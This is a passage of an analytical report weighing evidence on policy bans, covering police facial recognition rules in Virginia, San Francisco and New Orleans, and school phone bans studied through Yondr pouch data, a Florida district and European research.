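The 98% condition is weaker than it looks because it counts true positives, meaning how often the software finds a person who is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the suspect is in the database for 600 of them. A system at 98% finds about 588. In the other 400 searches the software should return no match, and the 98% figure doesn't measure how often it returns an innocent lookalike. Those searches are the most likely to end in a wrongful arrest. Picture quality matters too. Marcia Price, a delegate who opposed the bill, cited Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after software matched grainy shop footage to his driving licence photo. Washington State requires agencies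 to test the software in operational conditions before using it, which would come closer to catching that kind of failure.

### Proposition E in San Francisco

San Francisco's voters loosened part of their city's law but left the ban in place. On 5 March 2024 about 54% of them approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. It lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it to the Board of Supervisors, whose approval they previously needed first. The measure also lets them put up public cameras and fly drones without that prior approval, allows them to pursue suspects by car for any felony or violent misdemeanour, and cuts some of their paperwork.

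Proposition E left the ban on facial recognition in the code but weakened the procedure around it, which matters mainly for tools that nobody has banned yet.

### What New Orleans police did with their permission

Under the official process, a detective must exhaust other ways of identifying a suspect before asking a supervisor. The supervisor checks for reasonable suspicion and sends a still image to the fusion center in Baton Rouge. Staff there compare it with mugshots and other identified photographs, and return a name only if at least two examiners agree.

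From October 2022 to July 2023, detectives made 15 facial recognition requests, and the center ran 13 of them. The searches produced five possible names, two of them bad matches, and led to no arrests, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023), which drew on a report by the council's consultant. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* recounts a later federal audit that found 19 requests in 2023 and one useful match. Detectives used the tool less than twice a month, though supporters had called it vital in a city with 145 murders in six months.

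All 15 requests concerned Black people. Whether that shows bias depends on what the number is compared with. If each request had a 60% chance of concerning a Black person, slightly above the Black share of the city's population, 15 out of 15 would happen about once in 2,000 times. If 85% of suspects in the listed crimes were Black (an invented figure), it would happen about 9% of the time. The second comparison is fairer to the detectives, who choose among suspects, not residents. Either way, any errors the software made would fall on Black residents, and two of the five names it gave were wrong.

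### Project NOLA

The figures above do not include the face recognition that was producing arrests. According to a May 2025 Washington Post investigation in the AI Incident Database, investigators complained that the official process took too long and often found nobody, and some of them used another source.

Project NOLA is a nonprofit that Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, owns and runs. According to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), it has about 5,000 cameras, many of them on private businesses, and more than 200 can recognise faces. When a camera picks up a face on the organisation's watch list, the system sends an alert with the location to officers' phones. Staff can also search the past 30 days of recordings for a face to see where somebody has been. The police department has no contract with Project NOLA but let it put cameras on city property.

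| | Official route | Project NOLA |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a search | A detective's request, with a supervisor's approval | A listed face passing a camera, or an officer's message |
| Who checks the match | At least two trained examiners | The network's staff |
| Which crimes | 39 listed in the ordinance | No set limit; at least four people arrested faced nonviolent charges |
| Reports to the council | Required | None of the arrests appeared in them |
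| Known results | No arrests in the first nine months | A role in dozens of arrests over two years |

Official reports in 2023 made face recognition look nearly useless in New Orleans, but during much of the same period officers were quietly making arrests with it. The dozens of arrests are the best argument that the technology helps police find people, though they don't show how many alerts pointed at the wrong person or how many suspects officers would have found anyway. The police did not tell the people they arrested that they had used the software.

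Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick, Ferguson's successor, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the 2022 ordinance, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Within weeks ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA's cameras helped track one of them. Kirkpatrick then asked the council to legalise live alerts. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025) reported that she wanted the city to run its own system.

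Some people dispute that anyone broke the law. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a civic watchdog group, pointed to the exception for evidence that police neither requested nor controlled. "So, technically, no law was broken," he said in the commission's *Face Value*. His argument depends on the alerts being unsolicited. The 2020 version of the exception also required that the city not know the search was happening. If that requirement still applies, an officer who has signed up to receive alerts on a phone can hardly rely on the exception.

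Emails have since made the argument harder to defend. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained thousands of pages from the department. According to *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), they show that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects, which looks very much like making a request. In one email that month, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. Wollenweber filed a complaint, but the department dismissed it, saying the officers had not "used" facial recognition.

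Stanley works for the ACLU, which campaigns against the system. He infers that the use continued into 2026, but the emails stop in November. They are still good evidence for the seven months after the supposed pause because they come from the department's own files. Wollenweber also asked for any order telling officers to stop and found none.

New Orleans has neither loosened nor tightened its rules. Councilman Oliver Thomas, who was running for mayor, sponsored an ordinance to authorise live alerts, but the council postponed it several times and he withdrew it in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Moreno won the election and took office in January 2026. At the end of April 2026 the 2022 ordinance still applied, so an officer could lawfully ask the fusion center for a face search in a violent crime but could not use live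 facial recognition for surveillance.

### Does facial recognition reduce crime, and does banning it increase crime?

The main evidence of a benefit is a 2024 article in *Cities*, which the Deutscher Präventionstag's *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) summarises. The researchers applied a form of difference-in-differences to 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020, when police departments adopted facial recognition at different times. Homicide and felony violence fell after adoption, and fell further in cities that adopted earlier. The researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

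That last result does not fit easily with an earlier study by the same lead author. Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use of the technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. But the earlier study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether the gap existed before police adopted the software. The *Cities* study is stronger on this point, although it covers only violent offences.

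Its estimate may even be too low, because the benefit seems to have grown over time, as in Districts C and D. The greater concern is that the estimate is too high. Departments that buy facial recognition probably also buy cameras and other software and hire analysts in the same years, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from facial recognition.

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of adopting facial recognition would not measure the effect of a ban. Suppose 500 searches a year prevent 5 homicides in one city, while a second city runs 10 searches a year through a neighbour until its council bans them. If the benefit is proportional to searches and the ban stops all of them, the second city would have 0.1 more homicides a year. Many real bans resemble the second city's, and San Francisco's was probably one of them. The *Cities* data also end in 2020, when most bans were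 new or had not yet passed.

*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, is one of a few studies that look at bans directly. It used crime reports from 2017 to 2023 to compare eight Massachusetts cities and towns that banned police use of facial recognition with the other 285 municipalities in its sample. Of 12 crime measures, only vandalism showed a statistically significant change, and only at the loose 10% threshold. It rose by about 4 incidents a month per 100,000 people, but with 12 measures, about one should pass that threshold by chance.

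The vandalism result faded under one of the newer difference-in-differences methods. The same method showed a significant fall in robbery when Taliaferro counted crimes by month, but not by quarter. Results that vary this much with the method usually mean there is too little data. Homicide, the crime that prompted New Orleans to repeal its ban, was not among the 12 measures. Four of the eight places had no recorded use of facial recognition before their bans, so those bans may not have stopped any use of it.

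Taliaferro's results are consistent with a ban having no effect on crime, or moderately raising or lowering some crimes. They don't support his stronger conclusion that police have no basis for believing the technology improves public safety.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement* (Kim and Joo, 2025) is less favorable to bans. It found that clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, fell significantly after full bans, and by similar amounts across races and genders. The finding deserves serious attention, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the decline to the bans. Many date from 2020, when police departments in all kinds of cities were losing officers and solving fewer crimes. Losing a few searches a year also seems unlikely to lower a whole city's clearance rate noticeably, unless detectives were running many more than they admitted, which the New Orleans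 emails make more plausible.

Nobody has measured whether a ban reduces wrongful arrests, and there are still too few documented cases to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine nationwide by March 2026. A study would have to count something more common, such as wrong matches that investigators pursued, but departments rarely publish that.

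### Why these two fell and others stood

Rising crime does not explain the repeals by itself. Austin and Portland, Oregon, also had record homicide counts in 2021, and both kept their bans. Police access to facial recognition through another agency does not distinguish the repealed bans from the surviving ones either, because Boston's detectives also had it.

One explanation for the repeals is that lawmakers in both places had justified the bans as temporary measures until proper rules existed. New Orleans police wrote a policy in anticipation of the 2022 vote, and Green cited its safeguards when he defended his ordinance. Virginia's 2021 law said the ban would end when a statute authorised use, and Surovell wrote one. Neither man had to show that the ban had done any harm. San Francisco's supervisors justified their 2019 ban differently, declaring that the danger to civil rights substantially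 outweighed the benefits, an objection a police department cannot answer simply by drafting a policy.

Portland doesn't fit this pattern, since part of its rule is also meant to last until better policies exist, and the rule is still in force. Perhaps nobody there has proposed those policies yet. Two repeals are too few to be sure, but a school district that pauses chatbots "until we have a policy" is in the position New Orleans was in, and a company that wants the pause to end can offer to help write the policy.

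Who was still around to defend the rule probably also mattered. Aird had left the Virginia legislature before the repeal. In San Francisco, Peskin stayed on the board until January 2025, and Hofer was still in court in 2026. Williams, who had sponsored the New Orleans ban, was the city's chief prosecutor by 2025, and he and Kirkpatrick were both talking to the council about revising the facial recognition ordinance.

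## Locked phone pouches: the national study of American schools

Phone rules are easier to study than police bans, which left researchers with almost nothing to measure, because states test students every year and publish results by school, and the largest seller of lockable pouches knows which schools bought them and when.

Graham Dugoni, a former professional footballer, founded Yondr, the company that sells the pouches, in 2014. Its first customer was a biker bar in Oakland, followed by a school in San Bruno, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A magnetic pouch is key to enforcing school cellphone bans* (2025). A magnet seals each pouch in the morning, and students carry it until they open it on a magnetic base as they leave.

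In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) used records from the pouch maker Yondr to make the first national estimate of the effects of locked phone pouches. They found that after schools adopted pouches, phone use fell sharply, suspensions rose in the first year, and average test scores barely changed.

### How the comparison works

1. Yondr gave the researchers records of 4,607 public schools that had bought pouches since 2014. The researchers worked out each school's first year of use and dropped 351 schools whose dates they did not trust.
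2. They kept the middle and high schools that started in the 2022-23, 2023-24 or 2024-25 school year.
3. For comparison they took middle and high schools that had not adopted pouches by then, about 43,000 of them in the test-score data.
4. They gave more weight to comparison schools that resembled the adopters in size, location, poverty and racial make-up.
5. They calculated a separate difference-in-differences for each starting year and averaged the results. Because no school that already had pouches serves as a comparison, the estimates avoid the mistake that made the rule in District D look harmful.

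They also published their plan before estimating any effects, so they could not pick the most striking of several hundred possible results afterwards.

*Do Student Cellphone Bans Improve Academic Achievement?* (Klein, 2026) describes a comparison of 4,600 pouch schools, but that is roughly Yondr's whole list of public school customers. The main test-score estimate covers 1,777 of them, which is still a large number.

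The weighting in step 4 had to correct for large differences between adopters and other schools. Before weighting, adopters were far more often urban (58%, against 27% of other schools), and their average test scores in 2018 were about half a standard deviation lower, where the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread between schools. After weighting, the 2018 scores of the two groups nearly matched (−0.45 and −0.43), although the researchers had not used those scores to set the weights.

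Few schools that adopted pouches went from free phone use to none. In the researchers' survey of teachers, about 62% of pouch schools had previously had a "no-show" rule, which let students keep phones in a pocket or bag as long as they stayed out of sight, and another 23% had no formal policy. The results therefore describe the gain from replacing a weak rule with a strict one, compared with schools that mostly kept weak rules.

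### From 61% to 13%, or a fall of one sixth

Teachers in schools with pouches estimated that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Newspapers and Yondr quote this figure most often. It comes from a national survey with nearly 108,000 responses, in which teachers whose school had changed its phone policy estimated student phone use before and after the change.

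Other schools improved too. Teachers there reported a fall of 25 percentage points over the same sort of period, probably because many schools tightened their rules in milder ways. The calculation from the first section gives:

effect = (13 − 61) − (−25) = −48 + 25 = −23 points

If the pouch schools had followed the same trend as the other schools, about 36% of their students would have been using phones in class. The actual figure was 13%, roughly two-thirds lower. This is a large effect, though smaller than the 80% drop in the headlines. The researchers treat the survey as descriptive, and this estimate depends on how accurately teachers remembered phone use.

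The second measure used location data from Advan Research, a company that collects the signals, or "pings", that phones send through apps such as weather services. The researchers counted phones that pinged inside each school building between 10 and 11 in the morning, when most students are in lessons, and subtracted weekend and night-time activity to remove passing traffic. After schools adopted pouches, this count fell by about 17% relative to comparison schools, with a 95% range of roughly 8% to 26%.

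The fall grew from about 16% in the first year to about 26% in the third. Allcott and colleagues report roughly 30% for the third year, but they measured in logarithms, and a fall of just under 0.3 on that scale is about 26%.

One measure fell by two-thirds or more and the other by a sixth mostly because they count different things, so both could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 phones ping in a school at 10 o'clock. Thirty belong to students who are using them, and 70 belong to teachers, visitors and students whose phones are only switched on. If pouches stop two-thirds of the student use, 20 pings disappear and the total falls by 20%.

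Each also has its own blind spots:

- Advan counts a phone once if it pings at any point in the hour. A student who cuts phone use from 40 minutes to two may still count, so the pings can miss a large drop in screen time.
- Pings also fall if students leave their phones at home, which is a different kind of success.
- Teachers see phones on desks but not in toilet cubicles. They guessed in steps of ten percentage points, sometimes about a year long past.
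- Teachers who like a policy may remember the time before it as worse than it was. Satisfaction with the phone policy rose from 26% to 75% in pouch schools, so there were plenty of such teachers.

The two measures correlate only weakly across schools, at about 0.16. This shows that they pick up something in common, but the correlation is too weak to use one to check the size of the other. The researchers regard the pings as a conservative lower bound on the reduction in student use. The true reduction is probably closer to the teachers' figure, but nobody has measured it directly.

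### Rocks, calculators and a Google Doc

Van Nuys High School in Los Angeles handed out pouches one morning in February 2025. About four hours later, students had worked out how to open them by banging them against a table at the right angle, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A blow to the phone-free classroom*. Others bought strong magnets online or put flat rocks in their pouches instead of phones.

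A senior there gave the Los Angeles Times a longer list of decoys, including old phones, battery packs and calculators, which were the most popular. "I don't know anybody who has put their phones into a pouch," she said. She was describing one school in the first weeks of a rule that began midyear. If her account were typical of pouch schools, neither the pings nor the teachers' reports would have fallen nearly as much as they did.

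Staff at University High School, in the same district, watched students seal their pouches at the entrance. When a student claimed not to own a phone, the school called a parent. "We've actually had a couple of parents say, 'What?!'" the principal said. The school, which has roughly 1,400 students, confiscated about 15 phones in three weeks. Because that count includes only the phones staff found, it could reflect good compliance or poor detection.

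Some phone use moved to laptops. A student at Cold Spring Harbor High School in New York and her mother messaged each other during the day in a shared Google Doc. Pouches can't prevent this, and a school that teaches on laptops can hardly block documents. These messages were harmless, but students can also watch videos on the same laptops.

Dugoni told the Los Angeles Times that students would "keep finding different ways around" his product. The national estimates already include the effects of this evasion, because they measure what happened in schools that bought pouches, whether or not students used them as intended.

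Pouches cost $20 to $25 per student, not counting replacements. The Los Angeles district allocated about $7 million for equipment to enforce its phone rule, and about 250 schools there chose Yondr pouches. In Baltimore, the principal of Glenmount Elementary/Middle School stopped using pouches because students kept destroying them and the school had to pay for new ones. Staff now put phones in a locker each morning, which he called "smooth sailing". A Van Nuys teacher keeps students' phones in a $10 plastic wall caddy.

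Staff time probably costs more than equipment. In a British study of 20 secondary schools, those with restrictive phone rules spent 102 staff hours a week managing phones, and those with permissive rules spent 108, according to the University of Birmingham's *Managing phone use takes average UK school more than 100 hours*. Stricter rules apparently did not free much time, and with so few schools, the six-hour gap could easily be due to chance. The study, *Health economics analysis of restrictive school smartphone policies in secondary schools*, relied on one senior staff member's estimate at each school and left out the cost of pouches, which were rare there.

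### The first year

Disciplinary incidents rose in the first year with pouches, by an amount the researchers estimate is equivalent to a 16% increase in suspension rates. They converted the figure from an index that combines discipline records, which differ between states. In a California school of 1,000 students, where about 30 would normally be suspended in a year, a 16% increase means about 35. The statistical uncertainty runs from roughly 9% to 23%, so some rise is fairly certain.

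The estimate moved towards zero by the second year and was slightly negative by the third. The later estimates are imprecise, so they don't rule out a small lasting increase.

Thomas Dee, a co-author of the study, suggested to K-12 Dive that some students refuse to comply and others behave worse as they go through something like withdrawal. A strict new rule also gives students a new way to get into trouble, and students without phones may argue more with one another. The records don't show the reason for each suspension, so nobody can tell how much of the rise in suspensions came from students breaking the phone rule.

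The evidence on well-being is much weaker, though it received more attention. It comes from questionnaires by the survey company Panorama Education that ask students how often they recently felt happy, safe, lonely or worried. Well-being fell by about 0.2 student-level standard deviations in the first year, which would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. By the third year it was 0.16 standard deviations higher than it would otherwise have been, which would put that student at about the 56th percentile. For comparison, an earlier experiment that paused people's Facebook accounts for four weeks raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

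That looks like a dip followed by a recovery. But schools choose whether to run these surveys, and the well-being analysis has 3,382 yearly school results, against 153,968 for discipline. Split by starting year, they give a different impression:

| Schools that started in | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | Little change | Improvement | Significant improvement |
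| 2023-24 | No usable data | No usable data | Not yet reached |
| 2024-25 | Large fall | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |

No group of schools in the data showed both a fall and a recovery in student well-being. The fall comes mainly from the latest adopters and the gain from the earliest. The 2024-25 schools may recover in time. But the early schools may have been enthusiasts whose students accepted the pouches from the start, while later schools were following a trend or obeying a new state law, in which case their students may stay unhappier. Allcott and colleagues point out this problem, but it is missing from the headline of the announcement by the University of Michigan's public policy school, *Lockable phone pouches in schools improve student well-being over time* (2026). One of Allcott's coauthors works at the university.

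The suspension figures don't have this weakness, since discipline generally worsened in the first year of using pouches, whichever year a school started. So the first-year disruption is well established for discipline but only plausible for students' mood.

### Test scores, attendance and attention

The average effect on test scores over the three years was −0.004 school-level standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.010. A standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The researchers could rule out a gain larger than 0.008 student-level standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 50.3rd.

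High schools and middle schools differed, as these school-level estimates show:

| | Maths and English combined | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | +0.025 (standard error 0.017) | +0.048 (0.018) |
| Middle schools | −0.024 (0.012) | −0.027 (0.014) |

The only clearly positive result is the high school gain in maths, about 0.9 percentile points per student. That is similar to the gains in a study of Florida's phone rule and roughly a fifth of the benefit of having a notably better teacher. The combined high school gain could be due to chance. The middle school loss, about half the size of the maths gain, could also be due to chance, but this is less likely.

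The researchers suggest that younger students have less self-control and replace phones with other disruptions, and that middle schools had less to gain because phone use fell less there. The second explanation is shaky. Pings fell by 0.187 on the logarithmic scale in high schools and 0.140 in middle schools, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.08, so the difference could well be due to chance. Better support comes from a Pew survey they cite, in which 72% of high school teachers called phone distraction a major problem, against 33% of middle school teachers.

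Pouches didn't remove every phone, so a perfectly enforced ban might do more for learning. The researchers estimated the limit by dividing the gain from pouches by the share of student phone use they eliminated. If the gain is at most 0.008 and pouches cut use by 80%, removing all use would gain at most 0.008 ÷ 0.8 = 0.01. If pouches cut use by only 20%, the limit becomes 0.008 ÷ 0.2 = 0.04, or about 1.5 percentile points. This assumes that each phone removed helps equally. If one buzzing phone were enough to distract a whole class, removing the last few would matter more, and the calculation would understate the benefit of a perfect ban.

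Attendance did not improve either. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.056 percentage points, about a tenth of a day in a 180-day year. Students did not report paying more attention in class or feeling less at risk of online bullying. The attention result is somewhat less certain, because pouch schools and comparison schools were already diverging on that measure before the pouches arrived.

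Teachers tend to see it differently. About two-thirds of the educators in a survey that Klein reported thought phone restrictions had helped learning, behaviour, well-being and engagement. They may be noticing real benefits that tests and questionnaires miss, such as a noisier lunch hour. They may also be treating the disappearance of phones as evidence of learning, which is harder to see.

### One product, bought by willing schools

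The estimates concern one company's pouch. In a national Gallup survey in February 2026, only 8% of students said their school used lockable pouches, while 49% described a no-show rule. The results provide little evidence about rules that apply only during lessons, or about collecting phones in a locker, as Glenmount does.

Schools or their districts also chose whether to use the pouches, and weighting can correct for differences in size and poverty but not for the effect of a determined new principal. Among adopters in the teacher survey, 23% reported another major change around the same time, such as new leadership or a new curriculum. Most did not, and the scores of adopters and comparison schools had moved together before the pouches. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out other causes.

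The schools have been followed for at most three years, and only those that started using pouches in 2022-23 have data for the third. High school scores come from 26 states. The comparison schools' phone policies also kept changing, so the researchers ran a check that compared pouch schools only with schools whose teachers reported no recent change in phone policy. The average effect on scores was still nearly zero (−0.001), though the estimate was less precise.

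Yondr's role in the study does not seem to have seriously biased it. The company supplied the sales records, and the authors thank three of its staff for their help, but foundations and other outside funders paid for the research. Yondr stood to gain from favourable results, and the results were mostly not favourable.

### Yondr's press release

On the day the paper came out, Yondr (2026) announced that the study confirmed "significant, sustained improvements in student well-being, teacher satisfaction, and classroom focus". The claims compare with the findings like this:

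| Subject | Yondr | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use in class | Down 80%, from 61% to 13% | The same figures, from teachers' recollections; other schools fell 25 points |
| Phone use between classes | Nearly triple the reduction at schools that rely on "off-and-away" rules | Down 53 points, against 20 at all other schools |
| Classroom focus | Improved | No improvement in students' own reports |
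| Well-being | Sustained gains within two years | A first-year fall, then a gain among the earliest adopters |
| Suspensions | No mention | Up about 16% in the first year |
| Test scores | No result given | Average effect near zero |

The numbers Yondr quotes are accurate but selective, and two of its descriptions are wrong. The study's attention measure doesn't support its claim about focus, since the estimate was slightly negative. Yondr also describes the schools behind the 20-point figure as "off-and-away" schools, but some of them changed nothing, and the researchers counted those as zero change. Schools that tightened their rules must therefore have cut phone use by more than 20 points on average, so Yondr's comparison makes cheaper rules look less effective than they were.

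"Sustained" is also too strong a word for a gain that was statistically significant only in the last year observed. Averaged over all the years after adoption, the estimated effect on well-being was negative, though too uncertain to rule out zero.

A company spokeswoman told Klein that the pouches do "precisely what we've designed it to do", which is to limit access to phones, and the company is right about that narrower claim.

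### When to judge the rule

Supporters of pouches expect students to use their phones less, and so pay more attention and learn more. Phone use did fall on a large scale, but students' own reports show no sign of greater attention, and there is little sign of more learning outside high school maths. Students may have turned to laptops or to each other, or teachers may have spent the time they gained on enforcing the rule. A district that pauses chatbots, like the invented Alder Valley, relies on a similar chain of effects.

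Timing makes the pouches harder to judge. A school board that reviewed them after the first year would see suspensions up, attendance down by about 0.2 percentage points, and flat scores. Many boards would cancel the contract. Dee called the early results "sobering" but told Klein that giving up on phone restrictions now would be a mistake, partly because students' well-being recovered and then improved after the first year and the most recent adopters had slightly better scores.

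The discipline results support giving pouches time to work better than the well-being results do, because the rise in suspensions faded, whereas no group of schools showed both the fall and the recovery in well-being. Test scores are poor evidence for waiting, because the schools that had the most time, those that started in 2022-23, did worst. Their scores fell by about 0.05 school-level standard deviations in the years after adoption. Dee responds that society has since become more supportive of phone bans, so newer adopters start with better conditions. That may be true, but it concerns when a school starts rather than how long it waits, and the same recent adopters account for most of the fall in well-being.

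Supporters can also defend any failing rule indefinitely by saying that its benefits will come later. A board can guard against this by writing down, before the rule starts, which results it expects to get worse at first and when it expects them to recover. For pouches, it might expect suspensions to return to normal by the second year. If they don't, the board has a reason to stop, regardless of how people feel about the rule.

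A pause on AI probably wouldn't cause a similar rise in suspensions, since students would have nothing to hand over at the gate. It might instead disrupt teachers, who would have to rewrite any lessons built around the tools, and most of that work would also come in the first year.

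## Florida and New York: phone bans made by law, lifted and brought back

Florida law required schools to restrict phones, whereas Yondr's pouches were optional. In May 2023 Governor Ron DeSantis signed House Bill 379, the first statewide limit on phones in American schools. It barred students from using phones, earbuds and smartwatches during lessons. It also made districts block social media on their networks and teach older students about the effects of social media.

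One of the ten largest districts in the country went further and barred phones all day, including at lunch. Students had to keep their phones silenced in their bags. From 4 September 2023, after a grace period of about a month, staff could confiscate a phone until the end of the day and the school could suspend its owner. Figlio and Özek (2025), in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, used the district's records of test scores, absences and every disciplinary incident by date. The study measures the effects of a strict local rule backed by a state law, so its results apply less to districts that did only what the law required.

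### Comparing schools when every school has the ban

The district's ban started everywhere at once, which left no school without it to serve as a comparison. The two economists instead compared schools by how much phone use the ban could remove:

1. They took the pings that phones sent from each school between 9am and 1pm in the last two months before the ban. The data came from Advan, which also supplied the pouch study.
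2. They subtracted the pings on teacher workdays, when staff are in the building and students are not.
3. They ranked schools by the remainder per 100 students. The top third had about 73,600 students and the bottom third about 60,700.
4. They calculated how much more each outcome changed in the top third than in the bottom third.

Figlio and Özek (2026) report in *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?* that daily phone visits per 100 high school students fell 78% in the first year of the ban, from 46 to 10, then rose to 13 in the second. In middle schools they fell from 62 to 31 and then to 24. Phone activity elsewhere in the county barely changed, so the drop probably wasn't an artifact of the data.

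The authors regard their estimates as a lower bound because the ban also affected the low-use schools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raised scores by 2 points in high-use schools and 1 point in low-use schools. The comparison would give 1 point, less than the average gain of about 1.5. But the estimate is a lower bound only if the ban helped both groups. If it raised scores by 0.5 in high-use schools and lowered them by 0.5 in low-use schools, the comparison would also give 1, but the district as a whole would have gained nothing.

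A bigger worry is that the two groups differed and the data cover only one year before the ban. High-use schools had lower scores, more poor students and more middle schoolers. Scores and suspensions in the two groups moved together during that year, but a year is a short time in which to spot a divergence.

### Who got suspended

In the month after enforcement began, suspensions were about 25% higher than in the same month a year earlier. They had more than doubled from the month before, but some of that increase happens every autumn.

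Comparing high-use with low-use schools gives smaller figures. In the first year, the ban raised suspensions by about 12% and in-school suspensions, which keep a student in the building but out of normal lessons, by about 20%. Among Black students, it raised in-school suspensions by about 30%, to roughly 21 a month per 1,000 students instead of 16.

The estimates for white and Hispanic students were also positive, but small enough that they could be due to chance. In-school suspensions rose significantly for boys but not for girls. The records can't show why Black students bore more of the increase. According to The Hechinger Report, they also don't show whether schools gave warnings first.

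The 2026 article reports that the effects disappeared in the second year, which is true of the district-wide average but not of older students. In middle and high schools, the ban added about 17 out-of-school suspensions per 10,000 students a month in the first year and 18 in the second, against a comparison level of 107.

The average looks better because of elementary schools, where disciplinary incidents in the second year fell by about half relative to the comparison group. The phone ban is unlikely to explain that drop, since elementary students had far fewer phones to give up. This suggests that something else was changing in the high-use schools, which may have skewed the estimates for older students as well.

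Dothan Preparatory Academy, an Alabama middle school, made students leave their phones in a lockbox two years before the state had a law, and it didn't suspend anyone for breaking the rule. Instead, staff kept the phone until a parent came for it, which could take days. Charles Longshore, then the assistant principal, told Chalkbeat that fights became much rarer (*A new study confirms a hunch*, 2025). His account covers one school and has no comparison, but it shows that a school can enforce a strict phone ban without suspending students.

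### A gain of about one percentile

By spring 2025, the Florida district's average score was about 3.5 percentiles higher than in spring 2023, just before the ban. This increase doesn't isolate the ban's effect, because Florida had introduced a new state test in 2022-23, and scores often rise as teachers and students get used to a test. Students were also still recovering from the pandemic.

The comparison between schools gives a much smaller estimate of the ban's effect. On the spring test, which counts towards school ratings and course placement, high-use schools gained 1.1 percentiles more than low-use schools by the second year. That would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Averaged over all three tests in the year, the difference was about 0.6 percentiles.

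Middle and high school students gained 1.3 percentiles on the spring test, and boys gained 1.4. Girls and elementary students showed no significant gain. Figlio told Chalkbeat that the improvement was "meaningful but not game-changing", which seems fair, perhaps slightly generous. He also said that Black students were getting fewer of the benefits and more of the punishment. The claim about punishment is well supported, but Black students gained 1.2 percentiles on the spring test and white students 1.4, a very small difference.

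Unexcused absences, not counting suspensions, also fell by 5% to 10% in high-use schools relative to the others, almost entirely in middle and high schools. At that rate, a student who would have missed ten days without an excuse would miss half a day to a day less.

Figlio and Özek then estimated that better attendance accounted for nearly half of the score gain in middle and high schools. They used a mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect remains after accounting for an intermediate step. For example, if a ban raised scores by 1 point overall but by only 0.5 among students with the same absences, attendance would account for half the gain.

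One extra day of lessons seems unlikely to have done that much by itself. The authors call the analysis exploratory and note that absences may reflect other things, such as whether students feel safe or want to be at school. The attendance result also conflicts with the pouch study, in which attendance did not improve.

### England, Sweden and Norway

Economists in Europe had studied phone bans before any American state passed one. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy's *Ill Communication* (2016) covered England, *The Impact of Banning Mobile Phones in Swedish Secondary Schools* (Kessel, Lif Hardardottir and Tyrefors, 2020) covered Sweden, and Sara Abrahamsson's *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes, and Mental Health* (2024) covered Norway. For all three, researchers asked school leaders, sometimes years later, when they had banned phones, and compared results before and after the ban.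 A fourth study, by Goodyear and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Regional Health – Europe*, compared English schools at a single point in time.

| Country and study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| England, Beland and Murphy | 91 schools in four cities, bans up to 2012 | Exam scores at 16 rose by about 0.06 standard deviations, mostly among the weakest students |
| Sweden, Kessel and colleagues | Nearly the same method, bans up to 2016 | No effect on scores, and the data ruled out even small gains |
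| Norway, Abrahamsson | Middle schools, bans up to 2018 | Less bullying; girls had better grades and sought less care for psychological symptoms |
| England, Goodyear and colleagues | 1,227 students aged 12 to 15 at 30 schools | Less phone use at school, but no less over the whole day, and no better mental well-being or attainment in English and maths |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Goodyear and colleagues mainly asked whether restricting phones at school improves teenagers' mental well-being, which the Florida study did not measure. In their study, students at stricter schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day but evidently shifted that use to after school.

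Academic results are where the studies really conflict. The gain that Beland and Murphy found would lift a typical student by about 2.5 percentiles, more than twice Florida's, while Kessel and colleagues found none in Sweden. Goodyear and colleagues, who compared attainment in English and maths as a secondary outcome, found no link with stricter phone rules. Four explanations seem worth considering:

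- Strictness. It ought to matter, but it doesn't sort these results well. Florida's phones stayed in students' bags and scores rose slightly, whereas the pouch study, which looked at locked phones, found an average effect on scores close to zero.
- Age. Florida found gains only among older students, and the English gain was at 16. But Swedish secondary students were teenagers as well.
- Time. Florida's gains came mostly in the second year. A single snapshot like Goodyear's can't separate schools in their first year of a rule from those with long experience of it.
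- The phones themselves. The schools that Beland and Murphy studied had all introduced their bans by 2012, when far fewer students had smartphones. One would expect those bans to have mattered less, yet that study has the largest gain.

None of these explains why boys gained in Florida and girls in Norway. Chance and the European method probably explain part of the pattern. If a head teacher misremembers the year of a ban, some school years are wrongly counted as before or after it, which tends to pull the estimate towards zero. Florida's principals did not choose their bans, unlike the European heads and the pouch schools, and that is the main reason to take a study of a single district seriously.

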